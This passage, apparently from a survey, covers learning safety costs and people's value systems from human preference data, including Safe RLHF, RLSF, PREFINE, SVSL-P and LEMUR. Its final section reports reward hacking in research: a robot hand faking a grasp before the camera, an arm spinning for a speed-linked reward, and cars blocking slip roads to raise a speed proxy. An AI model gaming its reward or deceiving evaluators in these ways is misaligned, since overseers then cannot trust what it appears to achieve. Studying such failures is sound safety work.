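Earlier work on language models also compared each example with an imaginary one at the limit. Helpful answers can be harmful, so *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human judgements about a model's answers, records helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the same labelling scheme to train a model under a safety limit.

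Their labellers first marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. A labeller giving one overall ranking would have to decide how much each quality matters, and different labellers would decide differently. Labellers agreed 69.0 percent of the time about helpfulness and 66.5 percent about safety, but only 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

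Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Both the harmlessness rankings and the labels were useful. When they replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, training reduced harm much less.

Safe RLHF uses human comparisons to train a model that scores the harmfulness of each answer, called its cost. The researchers originally wanted every answer to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the penalty for harm during training. After three rounds of training, human labellers judged 2.45 percent of the model's answers to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.08 percent for the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The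 researchers also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Penalties of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier.

Li and colleagues later trained a small language model with the same kind of human labels. An AI judge rated PbCRL's answers more harmless than those of the starting model 82.1 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for Safe RLHF. This was their only experiment that used labels from people.

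Later work has changed how the limit applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays within its limit, and requires it to do so with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as it generates an answer. The same paper also describes SafeDPO, which trains the model directly on the labels without reinforcement learning.

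Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object to averages because they can hide rare but severe harm. Their method sorts the costs of a model's answers from lowest to highest and compares them, position by position, with the sorted costs of a reference model. Ideally the model has a lower cost than the reference at every position, including among the worst answers.

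But the basic version of the method counts only improvements. If the reference model's costs are 20, 20, 40 and 45 and the new model's are 5, 10, 15 and 90, the average improvement is 12.5, because the increase from 45 to 90 counts as zero. The method lets a designer guard against this by giving the highest costs most of the weight. In tests, models trained this way were about as helpful as those trained with Safe RLHF and less harmful, including on a set of prompts unlike the training data.

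### Asking only whether behaviour is safe

In RLSF, a method by Chirra and colleagues, an evaluator labels segments of a trajectory instead of comparing them, and calls a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, and the designer has to know the cost limit in advance.

Costs of 0 and 1 avoid the problem of scale, because a total cost of 90 means 90 unsafe steps. But they can't represent how serious each unsafe step is, so scraping a kerb and hitting a pedestrian would both have a cost of 1.

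The evaluator's answers don't show which step made a segment unsafe, so the program gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on single steps. In effect, the classifier counts a step as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Multiplying the probabilities that the individual steps are safe would make training unstable, because the product becomes very small. If each of 50 steps has a 90 percent chance of being safe, the whole segment has only a 0.5 percent chance.

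This can give a harmless step a cost. If drivers often cross a bridge just before a dangerous junction, the bridge might appear in six unsafe segments and four safe ones, and the program would count it as unsafe. If the evaluator makes no errors, the program can't count an unsafe step as safe, because an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the labels are error-free and cover every step, an agent that keeps its learned costs within the limit also keeps its true costs within the limit.

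The resulting agent can be far too cautious. When Li and colleagues gave RLSF labels for whole trajectories, its agent had a cost of only 4.26 on Button, where the limit was 40, but its return was −2.01, compared with 8.96 for the agent trained on true costs. Labelling shorter segments reduces the problem. In Chirra and colleagues' own test on Goal, with a limit of 40, a program labelled every step. The agent had a cost of 35.08 and a return of 24.65, close to the 26.16 of the best agent trained on true costs. A person would find it exhausting to judge single steps.

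To reduce the number of questions, RLSF limits them to trajectories with enough unfamiliar states. The questions become rarer as the agent's behaviour becomes more regular. This selection method worked better than choosing trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

The learned costs can also transfer to a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function for Goal with a simple robot called Point, then used it without any new feedback to train Doggo, which has a different body. Doggo's true cost was 37.31, compared with 40.86 when it trained on the true cost function. Its return was somewhat lower, at 1.20 against 1.45. The researchers had excluded information about the robot's own movements from the cost function, so it depended only on things like the distance to obstacles. A cost function that penalised a robot for moving too fast might not transfer as well.

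### Making an existing agent safer

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that does its task well but dangerously. It adjusts the agent's policy using 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones, without fitting a cost model or letting the agent act during training. The researchers used few unsafe trajectories because such data is hard to collect in settings like driving.

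PREFINE adapts DPO, which needs two answers to the same prompt. The equivalent for a robot is two actions in the same state, but two recorded trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state. PREFINE therefore takes a state from a recorded trajectory and samples a second action from the current policy. It trains the policy to prefer the recorded action if the trajectory was safe, and the sampled action if it was unsafe. It also trains the policy to imitate the safe trajectories. When Verma and colleagues removed this imitation training, the agent's return collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps.

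Nobody compares these pairs of actions, so some of the preferences are wrong. The sampled action may be safer than the one from the safe trajectory, and a mostly dangerous trajectory can contain many sensible actions. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this noise and rely on imitation to limit its effects.

PREFINE met the cost limit on 11 of 12 simulated tasks. With costs scaled so that the limit is 1, it exceeded the limit only on CarCircle, with a cost of 1.23. On HalfCheetah, the cost fell from 8.01 to 0.15, while the reward only fell from 0.99 to 0.86. On BallRun, the reward fell much further, from 0.95 to 0.41.

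In the 11 successful tasks, costs ended up between 0.03 and 0.42, so the agents may have given up reward they could have earned within the limit. Verma and colleagues used the limit only to sort trajectories into safe and unsafe ones, based on the simulator's true costs, and the training that followed had no limit to aim for. PREFINE took about an hour and a half, while two rival methods needed more than ten hours, but it gives the designer no cost function to inspect.

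### When nobody asked about safety

People's general preferences may also contain information about safety. Suppose some people want a car to drive fast and others slowly, but nobody wants it to crash. If a designer asks them only which trips they prefer, their answers will reflect both the speed each person wants and their shared dislike of crashes. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract the shared preferences and use them for new tasks.

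They first show that an ordinary reward model can learn safety. If everyone penalises an unsafe step heavily enough to outweigh their other wishes over a whole trajectory, they will all prefer any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model will also rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

But the reward model also learns the labellers' other preferences. In one of Lin and Brown's tests, simulated labellers who wanted a robot to stand still supplied ten times as much data as those who wanted it to run. The learned reward favoured both safe behaviour and standing still. Adding it to the reward for a new task that involves running would discourage the robot from running. If the designer gives the learned reward less weight to avoid this, the robot becomes less safe.

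Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their program infers from each person's answers the kind of behaviour that person wants, and trains a policy to produce each kind. A second policy then learns the new task by choosing between these behaviours at every step, using only the task's own reward. If all the behaviours are safe, their combinations should be safe too. When the behaviours are imperfect, the bound on safety violations grows with the size of their imperfections.

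The table shows averages over six simulated tasks. Reward is relative to a method that was given the true safety penalty, and cost is relative to an agent that ignored safety.

| Training method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus reward learned from general preferences, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Lin and Brown, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
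| Lin and Brown, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Task reward plus reward learned from comparisons of safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Both versions did better on average than adding the rewards together, though the first had a higher cost on two of the tasks and the second on one. Comparisons of safety alone worked best, so a designer who can choose the question should ask about safety directly, and use general preferences when those are the only data available. Wrong answers made Lin and Brown's agents less safe but hardly affected their task performance, so a designer who looked only at performance could miss the problem.

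The method learns to avoid whatever everyone in the crowd avoids. In the experiments this was danger, because Lin and Brown gave all their simulated labellers the same safety penalty. Real people might also all dislike noisy streets, and the agent would then avoid those as if they were unsafe. If only drivers compared the trips, their answers might contain very little about the risk to cyclists.

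## What happens when people rank values differently or disagree about their meaning?

Two drivers can agree on how efficient and how sustainable each route is and still choose different routes. In the earlier example, a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability prefers the highway, while one who gives it three times the weight prefers the centre. These drivers share a grounding but have different value systems. A value system is a person's ranking of trajectories by several values, and a common model of it uses one weight per value.

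The two nurses disagree in a different way, about what fairness means. If one thinks a fair schedule means equal workloads and the other thinks it means returning favours, they will disagree about some schedules even if both care only about fairness. No choice of weights can represent this disagreement, because the nurses would need different alignment functions for fairness.

A designer can tell these cases apart by asking people which option in each pair better promotes the value and which is better overall. The drivers will agree about which route is more efficient but disagree about which to take, while the nurses will disagree even about which schedule is fairer.

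### How one reward model averages people

Suppose 60 drivers care only about time and 40 care only about fuel. They compare a route through the centre, which is the quickest, a highway, which uses the least fuel, and a ring road that is almost as quick as the centre and almost as economical as the highway. If everyone answers consistently, 60 people choose the quicker route in every pair and 40 choose the more economical one. A reward model fitted to all the answers ranks the centre first, the ring road second and the highway last, so the agent always takes the centre. The 40 drivers who care about fuel get the route they like least on every trip, although the ring road would have suited everyone fairly well.

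The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent two groups, so it fits their disagreement as if it were indecision. For a single pair, a 60–40 split gives a fitted reward difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, the same as one nearly indifferent labeller would produce. If the groups were the same size, every pair would split evenly and all three routes would get the same reward, leaving the agent nothing to learn from even though every driver had a clear preference.

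*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* measures the harm to minorities in a controlled setting without labelling errors. A single reward model fitted to everyone matched people's preferences 46.9 percent of the time. Keeping the different kinds of preference separate while learning the reward raised this to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

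Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, found that accuracy also varies between users in several datasets of preferences about images and text. They measured this inequality by applying tools from economics, such as the Gini coefficient, to how accurately a model predicts each person's preferences. A model may predict someone poorly because the majority's preferences outweighed theirs, or because they answer less consistently. A designer who looks only at average accuracy won't notice either problem.

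### Inferring one person's weights from behaviour

If a grounding already exists, learning a person's value system only requires finding a few weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer them from what the person does, because they expect records of behaviour to be easier to collect than answers to questions. They assume that people act mainly on their values, that a weighted sum can represent those values, and that nobody wants to work against any of them.

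Their method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In a task where actions have predictable results, it assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to its return. With two routes to choose from, this gives the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. The name comes from picking the most random policy that still matches the person's average scores. The algorithm works as follows:

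1. Count how often the person takes each action in each state.
2. Guess a weight for each value and combine the value rewards into a single reward.
3. Calculate the policy that this reward implies, and how often that policy would take each action.
4. Raise the weight of every value on which the person scores higher than the policy, and lower the weight of every value on which they score lower. Then return to step 3 with the new reward.

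Suppose a driver always takes the highway and the algorithm starts with weights of 0.5 for both efficiency and sustainability. The route through the centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Their weighted returns are therefore −1.90 and −1.65, and the policy takes the highway on 56 percent of trips. The policy averages −1.97 for efficiency and −1.55 for sustainability, while the driver always gets −2.1 and −1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on efficiency falls to 0.487 and the weight on sustainability rises to 0.535.

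In the Firefighters task, the algorithm recovered every simulated person's weights to within 0.002, even with the learned grounding. For example, it estimated true weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800. However, the researchers gave it each person's exact policy instead of a sample of their behaviour. Real records would be shorter and would include choices unrelated to the person's values.

### When two values go together

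The method recovered weights less well in Roadworld, the driving task on Shanghai's road network. The table gives some of the results, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column shows how often the learned and true value systems ranked two random trips the same way.

| True weights | Learned weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
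| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The driver in the top row doesn't care about sustainability, yet the algorithm gave it a weight of 0.148 and cut the weight on efficiency by about a third. The learned policy still chose the same routes as the driver in every run, apart from ties.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that the two values are correlated, because cars on faster roads use less fuel and take less time. If fuel use were exactly proportional to travel time, moving weight from one to the other could leave every ranking unchanged. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) gives a condition for learning the weights from comparisons: the differences in return between the compared trajectories must span all the objectives. This condition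 fails if, for example, the difference in fuel always follows from the differences in time and comfort.

Watching which route someone takes gives even less information than comparisons do. A driver's choice of the highway over the centre shows only that their weight on efficiency is less than 2.67 times their weight on sustainability.

The wrong weights do no harm as long as the agent drives on the same roads, but they can lead it to choose the wrong route on new ones. Suppose a new route uses 1 unit less fuel than another, takes 0.25 units longer and is equally comfortable. The driver in the top row would take the quicker route, but the learned weights give the economical one a higher score, because saving fuel adds 0.148 and the extra time subtracts only 0.112. The weights would also mislead anyone who read them as a description of what the driver cares about. A designer could correct them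 by asking the driver to compare pairs in which one route saves time and the other saves fuel.

### Learning the value systems of a society

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons to learn what values mean and how different people in a society weigh them. Each person judges which of two trajectories better promotes each value and which one they prefer overall. From these answers, the SVSL-P algorithm (from "social value system learning") learns a single grounding for everybody, groups people with similar priorities into clusters, and finds a set of weights and a policy for each cluster.

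The researchers measure the result in three ways:

- Coherence shows how well the shared grounding matches what people mean by a value. For each person, the program finds the share of pairs that the learned alignment function ranks differently from the person's own answers about that value. Coherence is 1 minus the average of these shares. If the function disagrees with three people on 0, 10 and 20 percent of pairs, its coherence is 0.9.
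- Representativeness is the same calculation for people's overall preferences, with each person's ranking predicted from their cluster's weights.
- Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree. If it is close to 0, those two clusters are nearly redundant.

More clusters usually improve representativeness but reduce conciseness, so the goal is to minimise (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness). The grounding takes priority over this goal. Lagrange multipliers increase the penalty for errors about a value whenever its coherence falls below the best level reached so far. Without this, the program could improve its predictions of people's overall preferences by changing what "comfort" means.

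The program repeatedly puts each person in the cluster whose weights best predict their overall answers, then adjusts the grounding and the weights to fit all the answers better. If two clusters' weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, it merges them.

SVSL-P starts with a fixed set of answers and keeps fitting until coherence and representativeness reach 0.85. The agent then starts acting, and people regularly answer questions about the agent's recent behaviour. One network learns the policies for all the clusters. It takes a set of weights as input, so entering a cluster's weights produces that cluster's policy.

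### What the simulated societies showed

The researchers tested SVSL-P on the smaller version of Firefighters and on the Multivalued Car, the driving task with achievement, safety and comfort. The 15 simulated people in Firefighters shared five sets of weights, and the 28 in the car task shared 14.

SVSL-P was compared with two other methods, SVSL and PbMORL. SVSL learns the grounding and the clusters from the fixed answers alone, and the agent then trains on the result. PbMORL (2024) collects new answers during training but doesn't learn clusters. It also needs somebody who can say which trajectory is better under any set of weights, whereas SVSL-P only needs people to answer according to their own priorities.

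The researchers judged each set of policies by its hypervolume, which measures how good and how varied the policies are. With two values, it is the area between a fixed reference point and the policies' scores. If the reference point is (0, 0) and two policies score (4, 2) and (2, 5), the policies cover rectangles of 8 and 10 that overlap by 4, so the hypervolume is 14. The bottom row for each task shows what an agent achieved with the true rewards.

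| Task | Method | Representativeness | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | SVSL | 0.915 | 0 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 0.922 | 35.35 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 0.968 | 38.98 |
| Firefighters | True rewards | – | 40.52 |
| Multivalued Car | SVSL | 0.771 | 55,600 |
| Multivalued Car | PbMORL | 0.890 | 121,700 |
| Multivalued Car | SVSL-P | 0.908 | 119,700 |
| Multivalued Car | True rewards | – | 123,300 |

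In Firefighters, SVSL predicted 91.5 percent of people's overall preferences, yet its hypervolume was 0 in all ten runs, meaning that none of its policies scored above zero on both professionalism and proximity. The researchers explain that its rewards did not generalise from the fixed answers to the rest of the task. SVSL-P learned from the same kind of answers, but also from answers to questions about what the agent was doing, and its policies came close to those trained on the true rewards.

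SVSL-P's advantage over PbMORL is less clear. These hypervolumes count the policies for every set of weights that each method considered. When only the policies for the final clusters are counted, SVSL-P leads by 38.83 to 31.39 in Firefighters, but PbMORL is still slightly ahead in the car task. SVSL-P found more of the variety among people in Firefighters, with four or five clusters for the five true sets of weights, while PbMORL most often found two. Some of SVSL-P's clusters had different weights but led to the same policy, so separating the people in them did not benefit them.

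The method would also require far too many answers from real people. In Firefighters, 11 of the 15 people each compare about 300 pairs every 500 steps, answering three questions per pair. Over 200,000 steps, that comes to about 88,000 pairs per person, which would take 220 hours at three seconds per answer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that real applications need fewer questions.

Clusters can still fail a minority, because representativeness is an average over people. If the program correctly predicts the preferences of 95 people 98 percent of the time and those of another five people only half the time, representativeness is 0.956. The measures of inequality that Gowaikar and colleagues propose would help, as would reporting the lowest score.

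### Real travellers

In 2025, the same group tested an earlier version of the method on real choices by the Swiss train travellers described above. Each choice was between two complete routes, so the test involved no sequence of actions and no policy. When the program sorted the travellers into groups instead of fitting one set of weights to everyone, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found that the groups reflected the purpose of the trip, such as shopping or business, as well as people's preferences.

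This suggests that the groups reflect a real difference, since business travellers plausibly care more about time than shoppers do. But the purpose of a trip isn't a value. The same person may travel for work on Monday and go shopping on Saturday, and an agent that had put them in the "business" group would misjudge their preferences on Saturday. The researchers propose separating people's goals from their values and letting value systems change with the context.

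### A separate reward for each labeller

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use named values. It fits a separate reward model to each labeller, called a teacher, and trains six policies that balance the teachers' rewards in different proportions. The people concerned then choose among the policies. For example, one teacher may want a simulated robot to run fast while another wants it to move slowly and save energy. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on their rewards, the robot mostly follows the first teacher's preference, and with 0.5 and 0.5 it is trained to compromise.

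The policies share their experience, so a step that one takes can help train the others. Removing this shared memory hurt the results more than removing any other part of the method the researchers tested.

The LEMUR experiments used two teachers with conflicting preferences on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, controlling two kinds of running robot, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. Agents that learned from a single reward model fitted to both teachers' answers made no progress. Neither did agents trained on the simple average of the teachers' separate rewards, so keeping the reward models separate doesn't help if the designer then averages them. FPbRL, the method based on Gini welfare, made some progress on the drawer task but never closed the drawer.

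LEMUR came closest on all four tasks to an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards. This comparison favours it over methods that produce only one policy, because the researchers scored each teacher's results using the policy that served that teacher best. A set with one policy for each teacher could do well on this measure without including any policy that balances the teachers' preferences. PbMORL is a fairer comparison because it had six policies, as LEMUR did. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly higher than PbMORL's on one task (3.67 million against 2.27 million) and about the same on the other three.

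Programs acted as the teachers in most of these tests, and the learning algorithm had access to the weight each teacher gave the underlying objectives. In a further experiment without that information, LEMUR still found effective compromises. It also worked with three and four teachers, and 260 questions per teacher were enough to learn adequate policies.

The researchers then acted as teachers themselves, answering 200 questions each in under half an hour. One preferred fast running and the other calm movement. A robot trained only on the first person's answers took long, bounding strides, while one trained only on the second person's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. One of LEMUR's policies fell between the two. The researchers judged this by looking at the robots' movements, and because they had designed the method, they were unusually well placed to give it useful answers.

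Unlike SVSL-P, LEMUR doesn't assume that people agree on what a value means, but its rewards don't explain anyone's preferences. If two teachers disagree about a car trip, LEMUR can't show whether they weigh safety differently or have different ideas of what is safe. It also needs a new reward model for every teacher, which would be impractical for a whole city unless people were first sorted into groups.

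### What 21 people meant by "respect"

The simulated people in the tests of SVSL-P all understood each value the same way, so those tests can't show how much real people disagree about what a value means. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) studied such disagreement directly with 30 participants, 21 of whom judged whether an agent was behaving respectfully.

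Blair and colleagues tested a method called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment with an agent that moved around a six-by-six grid containing four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. It could pick apples, collect rubbish and enter its neighbours' orchards. Participants watched examples of its behaviour and explained in a few sentences whether it was being respectful. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then guessed what each person was basing their judgements on and suggested other things to consider, such as whether the agent stole apples. Participants also answered questions about examples where the model's predictions were uncertain. The model then used the conversation to predict that person's judgements, acting as a personal reward model.

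Every participant then judged the same 50 trajectories. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.336, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers identified 12 features that people used to decide what was respectful. One person looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set.

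Another result makes it unlikely that careless answers explain all of the disagreement. Blair and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's judgements and another on everyone's together. They scored the networks by balanced accuracy, which weights respectful and disrespectful examples equally, so guessing scores 50 percent. The personal networks averaged 59 percent with 30 judgements each, while the pooled network scored 48 percent with 630. If everyone had used the same definition and merely made mistakes, the extra data should have helped.

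The personal reward models based on dialogue were 68 percent accurate, compared with 59 percent for a version that used only people's first explanations. This is a clear improvement, but a model that is wrong about a third of the time still seems a poor guide for training an agent. The researchers did not train any agents. Participants also judged trajectories one at a time, so the study doesn't show how well pairwise comparisons would have captured their definitions.

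Some of these definitions would be hard to express as a reward for each step. Several people thought it acceptable to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had done the same first, or considered whether the agent picked up rubbish before taking apples. As with taking turns, the state would have to record what had already happened.

People's ideas of respect also changed during the conversation. Many started with a simple rule about staying in one's own orchard and added to it after seeing more examples or reading the language model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues regard this as reflection that helps people work out what they think. But the suggestions may also steer people towards the idea of respect they imply. Giving different participants different suggestions, and asking them again some weeks later, would help to separate reflection from steering.

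The other nine participants decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when an accident was unavoidable. They agreed more, with a kappa of 0.460, and pooling their answers did much less harm. When the networks received a list of the people and animals involved, the personal networks were right 79 percent of the time and the pooled one 77 percent. When they received pictures, which are harder to learn from, the pooled network was right 77 percent of the time and the personal ones 67 percent. The dialogue method was right only 65 percent of the time. Training a separate model for each person therefore seems most useful when people differ, and otherwise seems to waste scarce data.

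### One shared meaning or many personal ones?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that comparing people's value systems requires a shared grounding. If each driver had a personal function for safety, weights of 0.6 and 0.3 would not show which of two drivers cared more about safety, because they would apply to different things. A shared grounding also lets everyone's answers contribute to the same functions. But the researchers accept that people in a multicultural society may not agree about what a value means. Blair and colleagues found little agreement about respect even among people aged 18 to 39 from one university, although the study was set in a grid of orchards, where few people have firm views about what counts as respectful.

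Coherence can show whether a shared grounding is reasonable, but a high average may hide consistent disagreement between groups. Suppose 60 nurses understand fairness as equal workload and 40 as give and take, and these readings disagree on a fifth of all pairs of schedules. A shared function that follows the majority agrees with the 60 nurses on every pair and with the other 40 on four-fifths of pairs, so its coherence is 0.92. That score looks like near-agreement with a little noise, so a designer would need to check whether the same people keep disagreeing on the same kinds of pairs.

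If nobody notices the split, the program will also get the minority's priorities wrong. The 40 nurses will often prefer a schedule that the shared function scores as less fair. SVSL-P can fit these choices by lowering the nurses' weight on fairness, so it may describe nurses who care a great deal about fairness as hardly caring about it.

A designer could also divide a contested value into narrower ones. Participants who disagreed about respect might agree about whether an agent stayed off other people's land and whether it helped its neighbours. Their disagreement about the meaning of respect would then become a difference in how they weigh these two values, which SVSL-P can represent. This wouldn't work for participants who applied a feature only under certain conditions, because a weighted sum can't represent that unless the condition is part of a feature.

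Researchers could also group people by what they mean by a value as well as by how they rank values, and learn a separate grounding for each group. This would need fewer answers than learning a grounding for each person. In Blair and colleagues' study, each person spent about half an hour on a single value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave groundings that differ between people to future work.

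Separate policies work well for drivers, since each car can follow its owner's value system, but the nurses on a hospital ward share one schedule. Blair and colleagues suggest that personal reward models would still help in such cases, because a group could see where its members differ and then agree on a compromise, instead of being given one produced by averaging. The nurses would still need a rule for combining their views, and they may disagree about which rule is fair.

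## Does a reward that predicts the comparisons produce behaviour that has the value?

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs held back from training. Those pairs show the same kinds of behaviour as the training pairs, so a good result means only that the model ranks familiar behaviour correctly. Reinforcement learning then pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest, which may be unlike anything a labeller saw. For example, SVSL predicted most of people's overall preferences in Firefighters but produced no useful policy.

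### How a model can be 95 percent right and pick the worst behaviour

Suppose a labeller has ranked 40 trajectories from 1 (worst) to 40 (best). A reward model puts 39 of them in the right order but gives the worst one the highest score. It is wrong about only the 39 pairs that include the worst trajectory, out of 780 pairs in total, so it is 95 percent accurate. But an agent that picks the trajectory with the highest predicted return will pick the worst one. With 400 trajectories and the same mistake, the model would be 99.5 percent accurate and the agent would still pick the worst trajectory.

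The damage depends on how many trajectories the agent searches. If it draws five of the 40 at random and takes the one with the highest predicted return, the true rank of its choice averages 30.2, where 40 is best, compared with 20.5 for a random choice. This small search helps because most of the predicted ranking is right. Larger searches are more likely to include the worst trajectory, which the reward wrongly ranks highest. The average falls to 20.0 with 20 draws and to 1 with all 40, when the agent is certain to choose that trajectory.

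*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) first studied this in language models, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. As training moved a language model away from its starting point, its gold reward first rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more data made the fall less steep. Later work found the same rise and fall with methods that fit the policy directly to the comparisons, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

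### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Sometimes the comparisons themselves are wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the labellers judge depth.

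The labellers had answered sensibly given what they could see. Held-out comparisons filmed by the same camera would have contained the same mistake, so a reward model that favoured the trick could have predicted them perfectly. The agent had learned to do what looked like grasping to the labellers, and the remedy was to change what they could see.

### When the labels are right but the reward is wrong

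A reward can also fail when every label is correct. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. They made trajectories of varying quality by replacing some of an expert policy's actions with random ones. A program then compared the trajectories using the true reward. The reward model had all the information it needed and 52,326 comparisons to learn from.

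| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the learned reward was higher for the failed policy than for the policy trained on the true reward (45.0 versus 3.4 for reaching), so poor training of the policies doesn't explain these failures. The researchers call this reward misidentification, meaning that a reward has a low error on test pairs but leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimises it.

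In the feeding data, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. This ranks ordinary attempts correctly, but it also scores a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one in the mouth. In the reaching task, fast-moving arms had slightly higher rewards on average, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. The agent folded its arm and spun it much faster than any arm in the data.

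More comparisons didn't reliably improve behaviour. On the reaching task, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9 to 96.6 percent, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. On the feeding task, the same increase raised the success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 percent.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward does depend on. Hiding relevant inputs did more harm. In one set of feeding tests, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent when the reward model had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent with the same limited inputs succeeded 99.0 percent of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed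 to learn the reward but not to do the task.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately made colour a misleading clue. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each task's training comparisons the larger cube was always the same colour. When the researchers swapped the colours, the reward model's accuracy on the task of picking up a cube fell from 98.0 to 54.0 percent. When the model worked from images, its accuracy fell from 83.3 to 16.7 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model using images was mostly choosing by colour. The effect varied between tasks. When the robot had to push a cube, the accuracy of the model without images fell only from 100 to 98.7 percent.

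### How bad a policy can a small error permit?

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on the damage for language models. The gap between a policy's learned and true reward is at most

C × (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training data).

C measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from that data. It equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the distribution of the policy's behaviour and that of the data. This divergence grows quickly when the policy often does things that are rare in the data.

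Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is exactly right on 99 percent of the training data but 0.5 too high on the other 1 percent. Its root-mean-square error is 0.05. A policy that produces only that 1 percent has a χ² of 99, so C is 10 and the limit is 0.5, which is exactly how much the reward model overestimates the policy's reward. If the policy does something that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the result gives no guarantee. Accuracy on pairs can't replace the error in this formula, because the formula uses the distance from the true reward, which nobody can observe.

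Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask when optimising an imperfect reward is sure to do some good. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a starting policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars among human drivers had to keep traffic flowing, with average speed as the proxy. The cars learned to block the slip roads onto a highway, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

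If r is the correlation, the true reward is certain to improve when the proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, improves by more than

√((1 − r²) × χ²).

With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, an improvement of 0.44 is enough. With a χ² of 99, as in the last example, the required improvement rises to 4.34. A high correlation therefore gives little assurance about a policy that has moved far from familiar behaviour.

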